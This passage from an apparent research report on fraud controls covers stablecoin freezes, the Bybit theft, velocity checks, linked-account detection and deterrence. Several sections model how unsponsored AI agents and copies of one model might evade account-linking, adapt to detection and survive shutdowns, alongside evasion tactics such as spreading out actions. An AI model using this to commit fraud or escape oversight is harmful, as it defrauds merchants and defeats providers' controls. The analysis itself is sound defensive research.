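That freeze still had an effect. The group launched its own dollar stablecoin and advertised it as impossible to freeze, which it probably wouldn't have done if freezes didn't hurt. But a coin that only one criminal network uses is much less useful than one that exchanges everywhere accept, because holders have to convert it before they can spend it more widely.

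An issuer also has to act quickly, because once a thief swaps stablecoins for bitcoin or ether, the issuer can no longer freeze the thief's money, only the stablecoins that the other party now holds. Chainalysis found that some laundering services cleared very large transfers in an average of 1.6 minutes in late 2025, much faster than money left the Lloyds Bank mule accounts.

### The Bybit theft

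In February 2025 hackers stole about $1.46 billion, mostly in ether, from Bybit, a large exchange based in Dubai. It was the largest cryptocurrency theft on record. TRM attributes it to North Korea and calculates that it made up 51% of the value stolen in cryptocurrency hacks that year.

Because the blockchain is public, investigators could follow the coins from the start, and many exchanges were watching for them. About two months later, Bybit's chief executive said that 68.57% of the money was still traceable, 3.84% was frozen, and more than 27% had "gone dark", meaning that investigators had lost track of it (Devitt, 2025, *27% of Bybit Hacked Funds Have ‘Gone Dark’ After Flowing Through Mixers*). The Defiant's *Over 60% of Assets Stolen in Bybit’s $1.5 Billion Hack Have Gone*, which is undated but probably later, puts the untraceable share at more than 60%, or $868 million.

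After stolen money is frozen, the owner still needs a court or the company holding it to give it back. FATF's 2025 review reported that 3.8% of the money stolen from Bybit had been recovered, according to Comsure's *FATF urges more decisive global action to address illicit finance risks in*, but this was apparently the share that Bybit called frozen. In August 2026, Bybit (2026) reported that it had recovered about $48.4 million and that another $30.5 million was frozen at more than 28 exchanges and other companies. Together, these amounts were about 5.4% of the stolen money, 18 months after the theft.

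This result is far worse than that of the five bank thefts Florêncio and Herley listed, in which banks blocked or reversed transfers of about 80% of the money. Neither sample is representative, but a large gap makes sense because banks can often undo transfers. Ether has no issuer that could freeze it, so Bybit had to wait for the thieves to bring coins to a company willing to freeze them.

The thieves may still hold some of the other 94.6%, and they may have sold some to laundering networks at a discount, so it didn't necessarily all get past an exchange's checks. Nobody has published how much they tried to convert through companies that could freeze it. Those companies would have caught about 26% of that amount if it was $300 million, or about 7% if it was $1.2 billion.

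North Korea's hackers are also better organised than most criminals and have professional launderers, so an ordinary thief might lose a larger share of the stolen money. But most thefts don't lead to an international search or a lawsuit by a rich exchange.

An exchange could still freeze the thieves' remaining traceable coins years from now, whereas a bank recall usually comes too late after a day. The checks may therefore do more to delay the largest thieves, and to make them sell at a discount, than to stop them from cashing out.

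## Velocity checks and the detection of linked accounts

Investigators could follow the coins stolen from Bybit because every transfer linked one address to the next. Online services look for similar links between accounts, such as a shared card or device, to decide which accounts to close together. Most services start with a simpler control, the velocity check, which blocks or flags activity when one source produces too many events within a set time.

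### Counting events

A velocity check counts events by a key, such as the device, and acts when the count passes a limit within a time window. A shop might allow each device five payment attempts an hour, and refuse the sixth or ask the buyer to solve a CAPTCHA.

The key determines which fraud the check can catch and which honest people it blocks:

| Key | What it can catch | Who else it may block |
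|---|---|---|
| Card | Repeated use of one stolen card | A family buying several things in a sale |
| Device | One computer trying many cards | People sharing a library computer |
| Network address | One connection opening many accounts | Everyone in a large office |
| Merchant | A flood of tiny payments at one shop | Customers at a popular product launch |

Limits on network addresses are especially difficult to set because many people can share one address. Cao, Yang and colleagues (2014) found in *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* that most addresses used to log in to Facebook on one day had fewer than 100 users, but a few had more than 100,000. A limit high enough for the busiest addresses would be useless at the others.

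The limit involves a trade-off. Suppose 1% of a shop's honest customers make more than three payment attempts in an hour, 0.2% make more than five and 0.01% make more than ten. A criminal wants to try 10,000 stolen cards at the same shop. These figures are invented:

| Attempts allowed per device per hour | Honest customers blocked, out of a million | Days one device needs to try 10,000 cards |
|---|---|---|
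| 3 | 10,000 | 139 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 83 |
| 10 | 100 | 42 |

Tightening the limit from ten to three roughly triples the time a criminal needs but blocks 100 times as many honest customers. Even the strictest limit only delays the criminal, who can get more devices.

Companies also struggle to count the honest customers they block, because those customers may leave without complaining and some complaints are fake. In Stripe's spring 2026 talk *How AI changes the fight against fraud*, Jacob Witt of Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, describes how some users exploited its policy of not charging for failed requests. When Cursor closed the loophole, its forum filled with complaints from people who claimed to have benefited only occasionally, and the company almost reversed the change. It then realised that only someone who had exploited the policy repeatedly would have noticed, and concluded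 that bots had written many of the complaints.

### Card testing

Velocity checks are a standard defence against card testing, in which criminals make tiny payments with many stolen cards to find which still work. Merchants pay a fee for each attempt, and a flood of tests can bankrupt a small shop within hours, according to Stripe. Stripe also reports a wave of these attacks between February and August 2022, during which it blocked more than 20 million attempts a day at the peak.

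Stripe responded with dozens of new velocity checks, which blocked nearly 40 million tests that year, and with better statistical models. Together, its improvements blocked an additional 400 million fraudulent transactions and halved the number of card-testing attacks that got through. Stripe reports no increase in the share of legitimate payments it blocked. If the 400 million includes the 40 million, the new velocity checks accounted for only about a tenth of the additional blocked transactions.

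According to Visa's *Five Forces Reshaping Payment Security in 2025* (2025), counters alone achieve so little because they were designed for fraud that moved at human speed, and criminals now spread their tests thinly over merchants around the world. If 1,000 shops each receive five tests an hour and each has a limit of ten, no shop reaches its limit, although criminals are making 120,000 tests a day. Only a company that handles payments for many of those shops can add up the tests.

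Stripe, one such company, claims to have cut card testing by 80% over two years. In 2025 it reported that a new model had raised its detection rate for attacks on large businesses by 64% almost overnight. The Cognitive Revolution's *Stripe's Payments Foundation Model* says the rate rose from 59% to 97%. The 64% figure understates the effect on criminals, because the share of attacks that Stripe missed fell from 41% to 3%. If every detected attack fails, a successful one now takes about 33 attempts on average instead of 2.4, so it costs nearly 14 times as much.

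These rates depend on how Stripe labels card testing. Card networks don't label these payments, so Stripe created its own labels. The rates leave out any attack that the labels miss, so the true detection rate could be lower than 97%.

Enumeration is Visa's term for attacks in which criminals try card details in bulk. Visa's *Spring 2026 Biannual Threats Report* (2026) reports that losses tied to enumeration were 16% lower in the second half of 2025 than a year earlier, while the number of attacks Visa blocked rose 13% over six months. But losses can lag behind attacks. In data that Visa recovered from two underground card shops, 85% to 93% of the accounts had links to enumeration attacks from at least 12 months earlier. Some of the fall in losses may therefore be due to improvements that Visa and the banks made to their defences in 2024.

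### Accounts that act together

Group detection compares accounts with one another. An account that likes a few pages a day may look normal, but 500 accounts that like the same pages within the same hour do not.

Cao and colleagues built a system called SynchroTrap to find such groups on Facebook and Instagram. It works in four steps:

1. Two actions match if they share a target, such as a page, or a network address, and happen within a set time of each other, such as an hour.
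2. The similarity of two accounts is the number of matched actions divided by all their actions, counting each matched pair once. If two accounts take ten actions each and eight match, their similarity is 8 ÷ 12, or 67%.
3. The system joins every pair whose similarity exceeds a threshold. Accounts connected through a chain of such pairs form a group, even if those at opposite ends have little in common.
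4. The system discards groups of fewer than 200, because Facebook's security staff found that almost every account in the larger groups was malicious.

Facebook keeps its thresholds secret. Its results for August 2013 are old, but few companies seem to have published anything as detailed since:

| What the accounts did | How the system linked them | Groups | Accounts | Share of sample confirmed malicious |
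|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liked Facebook pages | Same page | 201 | 730,000 | 99.0% |
| Followed Instagram users | Same user | 531 | 589,000 | 99.7% |
| Logged in to Facebook | Same network address | 321 | 564,000 | 100% |
| Installed apps | Same app | 74 | 164,000 | 100% |
| Uploaded photos | Same network address | 29 | 120,000 | 100% |

Facebook's existing methods for detecting malicious likes, follows and logins had missed 87% of the accounts that SynchroTrap found in these areas. SynchroTrap's pass rate is unknown because nobody can count the malicious accounts it missed. Even with an error rate of 1% or less, it could have wrongly flagged up to about 9,000 people for likes and follows in one month.

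Facebook made the account holders in a group pass a test such as a CAPTCHA, rather than closing every account, and cancelled the likes and other actions the group had coordinated. This was sensible because many of the accounts belonged to real people. Among the app-installing accounts that staff reviewed, criminals had hijacked 43% with malware and 21% by tricking the owner, and only 29% were fake. However, 5% to 15% of flagged accounts passed the test and were caught again.

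Attackers can avoid SynchroTrap by spreading their actions out so that fewer match. Cao and colleagues argue that the system still limits the damage, and they calculate a ceiling on the number of accounts that could act on one target without detection. For a detection period of *w* time windows, the ceiling is the number of ways to choose half the windows, which is about 2 × 10⁴⁹ accounts for their example of a week of one-hour windows. That is too high to limit anyone in practice, though the true maximum is presumably much lower.

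The economic argument is more convincing. Attackers run many accounts from a few machines because machines cost money, and their customers want a certain number of likes by a deadline. Both make the accounts act alike, and an attacker who buys more machines or delivers the likes more slowly earns less.

Platforms can also detect fake accounts before they are used. Xiao, Freeman and Hwa (2015) grouped accounts that seemed to come from the same person and trained a model to judge each group as a whole, using patterns in names, email addresses and other text that users had entered. A fake profile that might look genuine on its own would stand out in a group of a hundred whose email addresses follow the same formula.

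Stripe now assesses sign-ups in a similar way for its business customers. Bakouch writes in *Expanding Stripe Radar to protect more of your business* that Stripe compares each new account's device, network address and email domain with past abuse at all the businesses it serves. Lin and Wang add that Stripe can tell whether someone has already used a card for free trials elsewhere, and whether those trials led to a payment.

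Stripe's figures suggest that creating many accounts is common at AI companies. In its spring 2026 talk, Stripe said it suspected 14% of new accounts there of this kind of abuse, and a month later Bakouch linked more than one in six sign-ups to it. One user had opened more than 86,000 accounts at a single AI company without ever making a legitimate payment. According to Subscription Insider, Stripe says it blocked more than 3.3 million risky sign-ups for eight AI businesses in one month. Some of the flagged users are probably ordinary customers, as with Stripe's figures on free trials.

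### When one account brings down the rest

Linked closure turns a small risk to each account into a large risk to the group. Suppose a provider has a 2% chance each week of flagging any given account, and closes a whole group of 50 when it flags one of them. The group survives the week only if all 50 accounts escape, so the chance that it falls is:

**1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%**

If the provider closed only the accounts it flagged, the group would lose one account a week on average. When the provider also closes the accounts linked to them, the group loses about 32.

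| Accounts in the group | Chance the group falls in a week | Average weekly loss with linked closure | Average weekly loss without it | Average account lifetime with linked closure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 50 weeks |
| 10 | 18% | 1.8 | 0.2 | 5.5 weeks |
| 50 | 64% | 32 | 1 | 1.6 weeks |
| 100 | 87% | 87 | 2 | 1.2 weeks |
| 200 | 98% | 196 | 4 | 1.0 weeks |

If a provider flags 2% of accounts each week and bans every account linked to a flagged one, replacing a $20 account would cost an average of 40 cents a week if it stood alone, but about $13 a week if it belonged to a group of 50. Very large operations, such as PurpleUrchin with its 130,000 accounts, are almost certain to have at least one account flagged, so they depend on the provider not linking that account to the rest. Smaller groups can survive if the provider rarely flags anyone. At a weekly chance of 0.2%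 per account, a group of 50 would be banned in fewer than one week in ten.

Providers usually can't find every link. Suppose each pair of accounts in the group of 50 has the same independent chance of having a link that the provider can find. When the provider flags an account, it could close only the accounts directly linked to that one, or it could keep following links from each closed account to the next, the way SynchroTrap builds its groups.

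| Share of links the provider can find | Average weekly loss, closing direct links only | Average weekly loss, following every link |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 32 | 32 |
| 50% | 20 | 32 |
| 25% | 12 | 32 |
| 10% | 5.6 | 31 |
| 0% | 1 | 1 |

Following links from account to account can find nearly the whole group even when nine-tenths of the links are missing, because each of the 50 accounts still has about five visible links and a path connects almost any two accounts. This advantage disappears when accounts have fewer than about one visible link each, since the group then breaks up into small, unconnected clusters. The operator therefore has to remove nearly every link to be safe from this method. Real links aren't randomly distributed, though, and a single card used by all 50 accounts is enough to connect them.

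Closing linked accounts can also harm honest users. Suppose a service has 10 million honest accounts, and each has a one in 10,000 chance of sharing something with a fraudulent group by coincidence, such as a hotel's network address. Closing every account linked to the group would then close 1,000 honest accounts along with the 50 fraudulent ones. If the provider required two independent links, each with the same one in 10,000 chance of coincidence, it would close an honest account in only one out of ten group closures. The stricter rule would miss more of the real links, but the table suggests that a provider can tolerate missing many of them.

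### Copies of one AI model

Group detection seems well suited to catching copies of an AI model. *Beyond the Sum* (Montes Sanabria and Alvarez Vecino, 2025) lists perfect replication and consistent performance among the advantages that AI agents have over people in a market. These qualities could also make the copies easier to link, because copies that start from the same instructions may choose similar usernames, write in a similar style, react after similar delays and pick the same cloud company. They may also share a payment source if one operator or parent agent funds them.

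The 64% calculation assumes that each account runs a separate risk of being flagged, so it needs correcting for copies. If 50 copies behave identically and the provider's software judges only their behaviour, it will flag all of them or none. The chance that the provider closes the group is then 2%, the same as for a single account. If half of the 2% risk is common to all copies and half is separate, for example because of random manual reviews, the chance is about 40%. Linked closure therefore works best when accounts differ enough to be flagged at different times but still share something that links them. Identical copies are easy to group, but the provider still has to notice that something is wrong with one of them.

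The opposing argument is that agents can vary their behaviour more easily than people can. Someone who runs 50 accounts by hand gets tired and repeats phrases, whereas a language model can easily write 50 different biographies. Stripe reports that generative AI has already made some older warning signs obsolete, including gibberish email addresses and inconsistent names. Xiao and colleagues relied on similar patterns in 2015. Visa's *Agentic Commerce* (2025) warns that criminals using AI agents can adapt "instantly" to detection measures, but it presents no test of this.

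The argument is strong for text and timing but much weaker for things that cost money. Separate stolen cards for 50 accounts would cost about $730 at the 2018 price of $14.55 each, and separate US phone codes would add $13 at the 2025 average price. Providers should therefore expect links through wording to become less useful first and links through payment sources to last longest. An agent like the blog-writing one, which earns $32 a week after paying for its model, could not afford a new card for every copy.

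SynchroTrap's results also apply only partly to AI agents. About two-thirds of the accounts it found had a target in common, such as a page to promote. Copies of an unsponsored agent whose only goal is to keep running may have no common target and no customer with a deadline, so they could work slowly and on unrelated jobs. They would still need servers and money, so shared resources would be the main way to link them. SynchroTrap would also have discarded a group of 50 copies, because it ignored groups of fewer than 200 accounts. If the copies used several cloud companies, each company might have only a few of them as customers, and a payment company or card network would be better placed to connect them.

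Measurements of agent traffic can't yet show whether copies of one AI model are easier to link than people are. Visa's own figures show a 25% increase in malicious transactions started by bots over six months in 2025, and a 40% increase in the United States, but they don't include totals or separate AI agents from simple scripts. A direct test would give the same ordinary task to 100 copies of one model, 100 agents built on different models and 100 people, then measure how many pairs in each set a detection system linked. If it linked the copies about as often as the people, group detection would have little advantage against agents beyond the payment sources and machines they share.

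### Shopping agents with permission

Shops have long treated automated purchases as suspicious, partly because few honest customers used programs to buy things. AI agents that shop for their owners make this rule less accurate, even if the number of malicious bots stays the same. Suppose a shop blocks all automated payments, and 90 out of 100 are malicious. If legitimate automated payments rise from 10 to 1,000 while malicious ones stay at 90, only about 8% of the payments it blocks will be malicious.

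Linked closure has a similar problem. A company that runs shopping agents for 10,000 customers may send all their orders from the same servers, using the same software and faster than people could. These customers would look like one large fraud ring to a system that groups accounts by network address and timing.

Several companies have introduced ways for legitimate agents to identify themselves. de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan (2026), in *RAILS*, list the main ones:

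| Scheme | Who is behind it | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted Agent Protocol | Visa | Lets a merchant verify which agent is buying and what it intends to do |
| Agent Pay and Verifiable Intent | Mastercard | Confirm the agent's identity and the user's authorisation at checkout |
| Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) | Google | Ties the user's authorisation to a limited set of actions |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) | OpenAI and Stripe | Ties the user's authorisation to a limited set of actions |

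Visa's scheme relies on cryptographic proof, which is much harder to copy than the look of a website or the style of a message. It also issues time-based challenges during a transaction and feeds data on the agent's activity into Visa's fraud models.

In the example above, suppose 95% of the legitimate agents' payments come with such proof. That leaves 50 legitimate payments and the 90 malicious ones unidentified, so if a shop blocks all unidentified automation, 64% of the payments it blocks are malicious. That is much better than 8% but still worse than the original 90%, and it assumes that no malicious bot obtains valid proof. The shop could also count purchases for each authorised customer instead of each network address, so that a busy agent company wouldn't set off its velocity checks.

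Until most legitimate agents use these schemes, merchants have to tell good automation from bad by other means. Stripe, which says it welcomes "good bots", now scores payments made through its checkout page by how likely they are to come from a malicious bot. A merchant can use the score to block automated purchases of limited-edition goods, for example, while allowing other automated orders.

Schemes that prove an agent's identity and permission do not show that it did what the person who authorised it wanted. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan, who propose their own system to fill this gap, point out that an agent can have valid authorisation, pay an honest merchant and still buy the wrong thing. An unsponsored agent without borrowed or stolen permission would remain among the unidentified bots, which merchants will have more reason to block as legitimate agents adopt the schemes.

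## Deterrence and actors who cannot be prosecuted

When a provider closes a group of linked accounts, the person who opened them loses money but can start again the next day. A court can impose a much harsher penalty, and the prospect of one may stop other people from trying. An identity or payment control can therefore block some attempts, make the successful ones more expensive, and deter people who think it might help the police find them.

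The selfie that a bank takes at sign-up can block criminals, raise their expenses and deter them. The bank refuses applicants whose faces don't match their documents, so criminals need more attempts for each account. The bank also keeps a picture that the police can use, and some people won't risk being identified. An AI agent would face the same refusals and expense as a person, but no court can convict software. If fear of prosecution accounts for much of the controls' effect, their record against human criminals overstates how well they would work against agents.

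### When a crime pays

The standard account of this fear comes from Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay he first published in 1968. Becker, an economist, assumed that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from spending the same time and money on something else. For someone who is indifferent to risk and has nothing better to do, the condition is:

**a crime pays when gain > chance of conviction × cost of the sanction**

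The cost of a prison sentence includes the earnings the prisoner loses and the value they put on their freedom. Suppose a fraud brings in $10,000 and a conviction would cost the criminal $200,000. At a 2% chance of conviction, the expected punishment is $4,000, so the fraud is still profitable. At 5%, the expected punishment is $10,000, which cancels out the gain.

In this formula, doubling the sentence deters as much as doubling the chance of conviction. But Becker noted that people with experience of the courts thought the chance of conviction mattered more. His theory can explain this only if offenders like risk. A 10% chance of losing $1,000 and a 1% chance of losing $10,000 both cost $100 on average, but someone who likes risk would rather face the 1% chance.

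In *Deterrence*, a chapter that draws on his 2013 review of the research, the criminologist Daniel Nagin also concludes that certainty matters more than severity, but he means the certainty of being caught, whatever punishment follows. He suggests a different reason from Becker's, which is that people who are arrested can lose their jobs and the respect of friends and family, even if the sentence is light.

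Nagin's evidence on severity comes from several careful studies. People in California who faced at least 25 years in prison for one more serious offence had arrest rates about 20% lower than similar people who didn't face that sentence. Longer sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect, and young people in Florida didn't commit noticeably fewer crimes when they turned 18 and faced adult courts. By contrast, the imminent threat of even a short time in jail made people much more likely to pay overdue fines. None of these studies concerns online fraud, but the general lesson that certain punishment deters more than severe punishment probably applies there too. The National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016) makes the strong claim that even draconian punishment doesn't deter criminals who see only a slim chance of being caught.

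### How often fraud leads to a charge

In England and Wales, that chance is very small. The Home Office's *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2024 to 2025* gives these figures for the year to March 2025. Computer misuse covers hacking and similar offences.

| | Offences recorded | Referred to a police force | Led to a charge or summons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 1,225,778 | 50,715 (4.1%) | 5,530 (0.45%) |
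| Computer misuse | 55,576 | 2,202 (4.0%) | 61 (0.11%) |

By comparison, 6.3% of crimes such as theft and violence led to a charge that year, according to the Home Office's *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2025 to 2026* (2026). That is 14 times the rate for fraud. The 2026 edition has no fraud figures because the police are moving to a new reporting system.

The charge rate for fraud is approximate because some charges relate to offences from earlier years. About three-quarters of the fraud records came from Cifas and UK Finance, and police may rarely investigate those. Even if every charge came from the other quarter, the rate for that quarter would be only 1.8%.

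Most cases never reach a local detective, because the national bureau that receives the reports passes on only those with a viable lead. Police forces closed 42,847 fraud cases during the year, 13% of them with a charge. The Home Office explains that fraudsters often work anonymously from other countries and leave little physical evidence.

These rates can be used in Becker's condition. If a conviction costs a fraudster £100,000 and covers 50 frauds, the punishment is £2,000 per fraud. At a 0.45% chance of a charge, the expected punishment is £9 per fraud, even if every charge leads to a conviction. The average case of remote card fraud in the UK brought in £132 in 2025, so the crime pays easily. It would stop paying if each conviction covered only one or two frauds, because the expected punishment would then be £451 or £226 per fraud.

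The average probably covers large differences between offenders. If people abroad whom the police never charge committed four-fifths of the frauds, the rate for everyone else would be about 2.3%. The expected punishment would then be £45 per fraud, five times the average but still well below the gain.

### Police action against attack services

The market for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website or home connection with traffic until it stops working, gives some of the best measurements of what police action does to an online crime. Websites known as booters sell these attacks, often for $10 to $20 a month. Collier, Thomas and colleagues, in *Booting the Booters* (2019), counted attacks each week using decoy machines that booters mistook for useful ones. They predicted the number of attacks from June 2016 to April 2019 from the long-term trend and the season, then looked for periods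 when it fell well below the prediction:

| Event | Change in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Popular hacking forum closes its booter section, October 2016 | −30% | 13 weeks |
| Court sentences a man linked to the booter vDOS, December 2017 | −24% | 3 weeks |
| Police take down Webstresser, the largest booter, and arrest its alleged administrators, April 2018 | −21% | 3 weeks |
| Court sentences an author of the Mirai attack software, October 2018 | −40% | 8 weeks |
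| FBI seizes 15 booter addresses and announces three arrests, December 2018 | −32% | 10 weeks |

Collier and colleagues conclude that court cases had no consistent effect, because the drops varied widely between countries and other events may have disrupted the market. They also identified the drops first and then matched them to events, so some matches could be coincidences. A two-year sentence for the operator of another booter in April 2017 matched no drop.

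The two longest effects followed actions that made booters harder to find or use. The FBI operation combined seizures with arrests, so we can't tell from its result how much of the fall was due to fear. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp et al., 2019) studied the same operation with data from internet companies and found only a temporary reduction in attack traffic.

A cheap advertising campaign seems to have worked at least as well as the arrests. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google adverts that told people searching for booters that attacks are illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing, while those on American targets kept rising. Collier and colleagues think the adverts corrected a common belief that the attacks are practically legal, rather than changing how people weighed the risk.

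In December 2022, police in several countries took down 48 booters at once and arrested seven people. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) found that more than half of the sites returned, typically within a day. The sites that returned under new addresses attracted 80% to 90% less traffic, but the number of attacks worldwide fell by only 20% to 40% and recovered in about six weeks. The usual Christmas lull may explain part of that fall. Police seized another 13 addresses in May 2023, but all of those booters came back and the number of attacks barely changed.

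However, 23 of the 48 booters never returned. At least one operator wrote that the work had become too risky, and users of a hacking forum seemed more afraid of arrest than they had been five years earlier. Vu and colleagues suggest that takedowns may drive out only the less committed operators. This fits with Nagin's 2013 review, as quoted on the blog Exploring the Problem Space (2022), which found that novices rate their own risk of being caught higher than experienced offenders do.

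### The people who never tried

Some people will argue that human base rates understate what AI agents could do, because agents have no punishment to fear. This argument has some merit, because fraud records leave out people whom the threat of prison deterred from trying.

But deterrence affects the number of attempts more directly than the pass rate. Suppose 1,000 people could try to open accounts under false names, and fear of prosecution stops 900 of them. The other 100 try and 30 succeed, a pass rate of 30%. If the fear disappeared and the 900 were equally skilled, 300 people would succeed and the pass rate would stay the same. If the 900 were novices who succeeded only 10% of the time, 120 people would succeed and the pass rate would fall to 12%. Total losses to human criminals could therefore be far lower than the losses that actors with no fear of prosecution would cause, even if those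 actors succeeded less often.

Fear also changes how strict a control has to be. The cost of an attempt and the expected punishment can go into one formula:

**profit per attempt = pass rate × gain − cost of the attempt − chance of conviction × cost of the sanction**

Suppose each success brings in $1,000, an attempt costs $2, and each attempt carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a conviction that costs a person $50,000:

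| Pass rate | Average profit for a person | Average profit for an agent that can't be convicted |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $48 | $98 |
| 5% | −$2 | $48 |
| 1% | −$42 | $8 |
| 0.1% | −$51 | −$1 |

The person gives up when the pass rate falls below 5.2%, but the agent continues until it falls below 0.2%. A provider that saw human fraud disappear after cutting the pass rate from 10% to 1% might wrongly conclude that the check would also stop agents.

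With weaker enforcement, the difference between the person and the agent nearly disappears. If the chance of conviction were 1 in 100,000, the person would continue until the pass rate fell to 0.25%, almost the same threshold as the agent's. The claim is therefore strongest for amateurs in countries where the police pursue fraud. The British figures suggest that enforcement already does little to deter many professional fraudsters.

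Some people are missing from the record for reasons other than legal deterrence. Becker's theory allows for people who avoid crime because they have a good job or think it is wrong. Whether an agent would commit fraud also depends on its training and instructions, so even without the threat of prosecution, not every agent would necessarily try.

### Offenders beyond extradition

Criminals in countries that don't extradite suspects are a natural comparison group because foreign courts can rarely punish them. If they attempt far more fraud than similar people within reach of those courts, fear of those courts probably deters a lot of fraud. If both groups get past identity and payment controls equally often, human success rates may be a fair guide to how often an AI agent that can't be punished would succeed.

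Collier and colleagues offer a rough test. They point out that attacks fell in the United States and much of Europe after the Webstresser arrests in April 2018, but not significantly in Russia, as they would expect given its approach to extradition. Their estimates for other events make the pattern less clear:

| Event | United States | Germany | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| vDOS sentence | −4%* | −4%* | −37% |
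| Webstresser takedown and arrests | −24% | −29% | −16%* |
| Mirai sentence | −31% | −32% | −5%* |
| FBI seizures and arrests | −49% | −28% | −33% |

*Not statistically significant.

The Webstresser estimate for Russia is uncertain, ranging from a 33% fall to a 6% rise, which includes the American result. After a British court gave a 19-year-old a suspended sentence in the vDOS case, attacks on Russian targets fell more than those on any other country studied, and fear of a British court is unlikely to explain that. The paper's discussion also lists Russia among the countries with no significant fall after the FBI operation, which contradicts the estimate in the table.

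The figures also group attacks by the country the victim is in. Collier and colleagues assume that attackers and victims are often in the same country. The results can't show whether people beyond the reach of extradition ignore foreign arrests.

Thefts by North Korea's hackers are clearer evidence of what people can do when foreign police can't reach them. Eighteen months after the Bybit theft, the owner had recovered or frozen only about 5% of the money. But a government protects those hackers and pays for their training, so they would be a poor guide to what an ordinary AI agent could do.

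A payment company could make a better comparison between fraudsters in countries that extradite suspects and fraudsters in countries that don't. It could measure how often each group tries and succeeds with similar stolen cards. It would have to exclude anyone whose location it couldn't establish, since criminals often hide where they are.

### What can still reach an agent

An agent can't go to prison, but a provider can shut it down. Losing an account is an expense for a person, but it ends any copy of an agent that runs on that account's server. Nagin distinguishes deterrence from incapacitation, which prevents crime by locking up the offender, and a shutdown mainly incapacitates. Unlike prison, which stops a person from opening accounts anywhere, shutting down one copy of an agent doesn't affect its copies at other providers.

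The threat of a shutdown could also deter an agent that predicts it and tries to avoid it. In Becker's condition, the sanction would be everything the agent stands to lose. If that were a $20 account and $80 in savings, a $10 fraud would be profitable on average until the chance of a shutdown reached 10%. For a person who would lose $50,000 from a conviction, the same fraud would stop being profitable at a 0.02% chance of conviction. Because the agent has so little to lose, providers would have to catch it often to deter it.

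Providers could also act quickly. A review by the research company NSI (2024) ranks the speed of punishment second to its certainty and ahead of its severity. A provider can close an account within hours, while police arrested Ho Jun Jia about 20 months after AWS suspended his account. Nagin is less sure that speed matters, partly because some people would rather get a punishment over with.

Seizing money works much the same way on an agent as on a person. Banks and stablecoin issuers can freeze an agent's funds, though they can't freeze ether. The agent may have a harder time getting the money back, because it has no legal standing to go to court.

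Courts and regulators can also punish the companies an agent depends on. Fines can work well because companies have money and can be found, and the threat of fines made banks drop spam sellers. Similar fines for cloud companies could encourage them to look for unsponsored agents, but could also lead them to refuse honest customers. Holding the developer liable would be harder if anyone could download the model, because a court would have to decide whether the developer or the person who first started the agent was responsible.

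People who help an agent can still go to prison. An agent might need someone to hold a bank account, show their face to a camera or receive a laptop. Suppose a mule charges $20 a week, or $1,040 a year, to hold an account, and expects a conviction to cost $50,000. The job is worthwhile only if the chance of conviction is below about 2% a year. At 5%, the mule would need at least $48 a week, but the blog-writing agent has only $32 a week left after paying for its model. The mule's fear of conviction would then stop the agent, provided the mule knew the work was criminal.

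## What crime records leave out

About 0.45% of the frauds recorded in England and Wales in the year to March 2025 led to a charge, but most frauds never enter the records. The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) estimated from a household survey that people experienced 4.2 million frauds that year. The 5,530 charges equal 0.13% of that number, or about one charge for every 760 frauds. The expected punishment would then fall from £9 per fraud to less than £3. The real chance of a charge is probably lower still, because some of the charges must relate to frauds against businesses, which the survey leaves out.

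The survey's second count shows this gap. Most figures on identity and payment controls have no second count to compare against, so readers have to work out which cases are missing and what difference they make.

### Where cases drop out

A criminal's attempt, whether it fails or succeeds, can be left out of crime statistics at several stages before they are published. Leaving out failed attempts makes controls look weaker than they are, and leaving out successful ones makes them look stronger.

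| What happens to the case | What the record loses | Controls look |
|---|---|---|
| A check refuses the attempt and nobody logs it as fraud | Failures | Weaker |
| Nobody notices the fraud | Successes | Stronger |
| The victim notices but doesn't report it | Successes | Stronger |
| The company writes the loss off as a bad debt | Successes | Stronger |
| A security company publishes only its most striking cases | Failures and small successes | Weaker |

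Failed attempts are the hardest to recover, because a refused order causes no loss for anyone to report.

Even the better statistics miss some fraud. In 2010 British banks reported £135 million of online card fraud. Anderson, Barton and colleagues treat that figure as a minimum in *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (2012), because some cardholders don't notice a false charge, some don't report it, and banks wrongly reject some claims. They also suspect that bank losses fell after 2008 partly because banks shifted more of the cost to merchants and cardholders.

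Recorded cases can also fall because a fraud has become harder to notice. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High* reports that "false identity" filings to Cifas, the British fraud prevention service, fell by 35% in the first half of 2026, even though Cifas was increasingly concerned about synthetic identities and manipulated documents. The filings can't show whether criminals used fewer false identities or companies recognised fewer of them.

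Victims report online crime much less often than violence. According to *Measuring Cybercrime and Cyberdeviance in Surveys* (Buil-Gil, Trajtenberg and Aebi, 2025), a 2019–20 survey found that victims had reported 13% of cyber-enabled frauds and 4% of computer misuse, compared with 49% of violence.

Cloud companies can record fraud as bad debt, as lenders do, because a provider that writes off a $300 bill may never check whether the customer was real.

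Security vendors have a reason to make criminals look formidable. Anderson and colleagues found that published statistics persistently exaggerated the number of phishing websites and attackers. As a result, some police forces thought the problem was too large and scattered to tackle, even though a few gangs were behind many of the incidents. When vendors describe their own products, they have a reason to make criminals look easier to stop. Microblink published its excellent result in the US government's document tests, while press reports identify the weaker systems only by number.

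These biases can partly cancel out. The odds of success are the number of successes divided by the number of failures, and the odds in the records follow this formula:

**recorded odds = true odds × (share of successes recorded ÷ share of failures recorded)**

Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts, of which 300 succeed, so the true pass rate is 30%. A company notices 60 of the successes. The pass rate in its records then depends on how many failures it logs as fraud:

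| Successes recorded | Failures recorded | Pass rate in the records |
|---|---|---|
| 60 of 300 (20%) | 50 of 700 (7%) | 55% |
| 60 of 300 (20%) | 140 of 700 (20%) | 30% |
| 60 of 300 (20%) | 350 of 700 (50%) | 15% |

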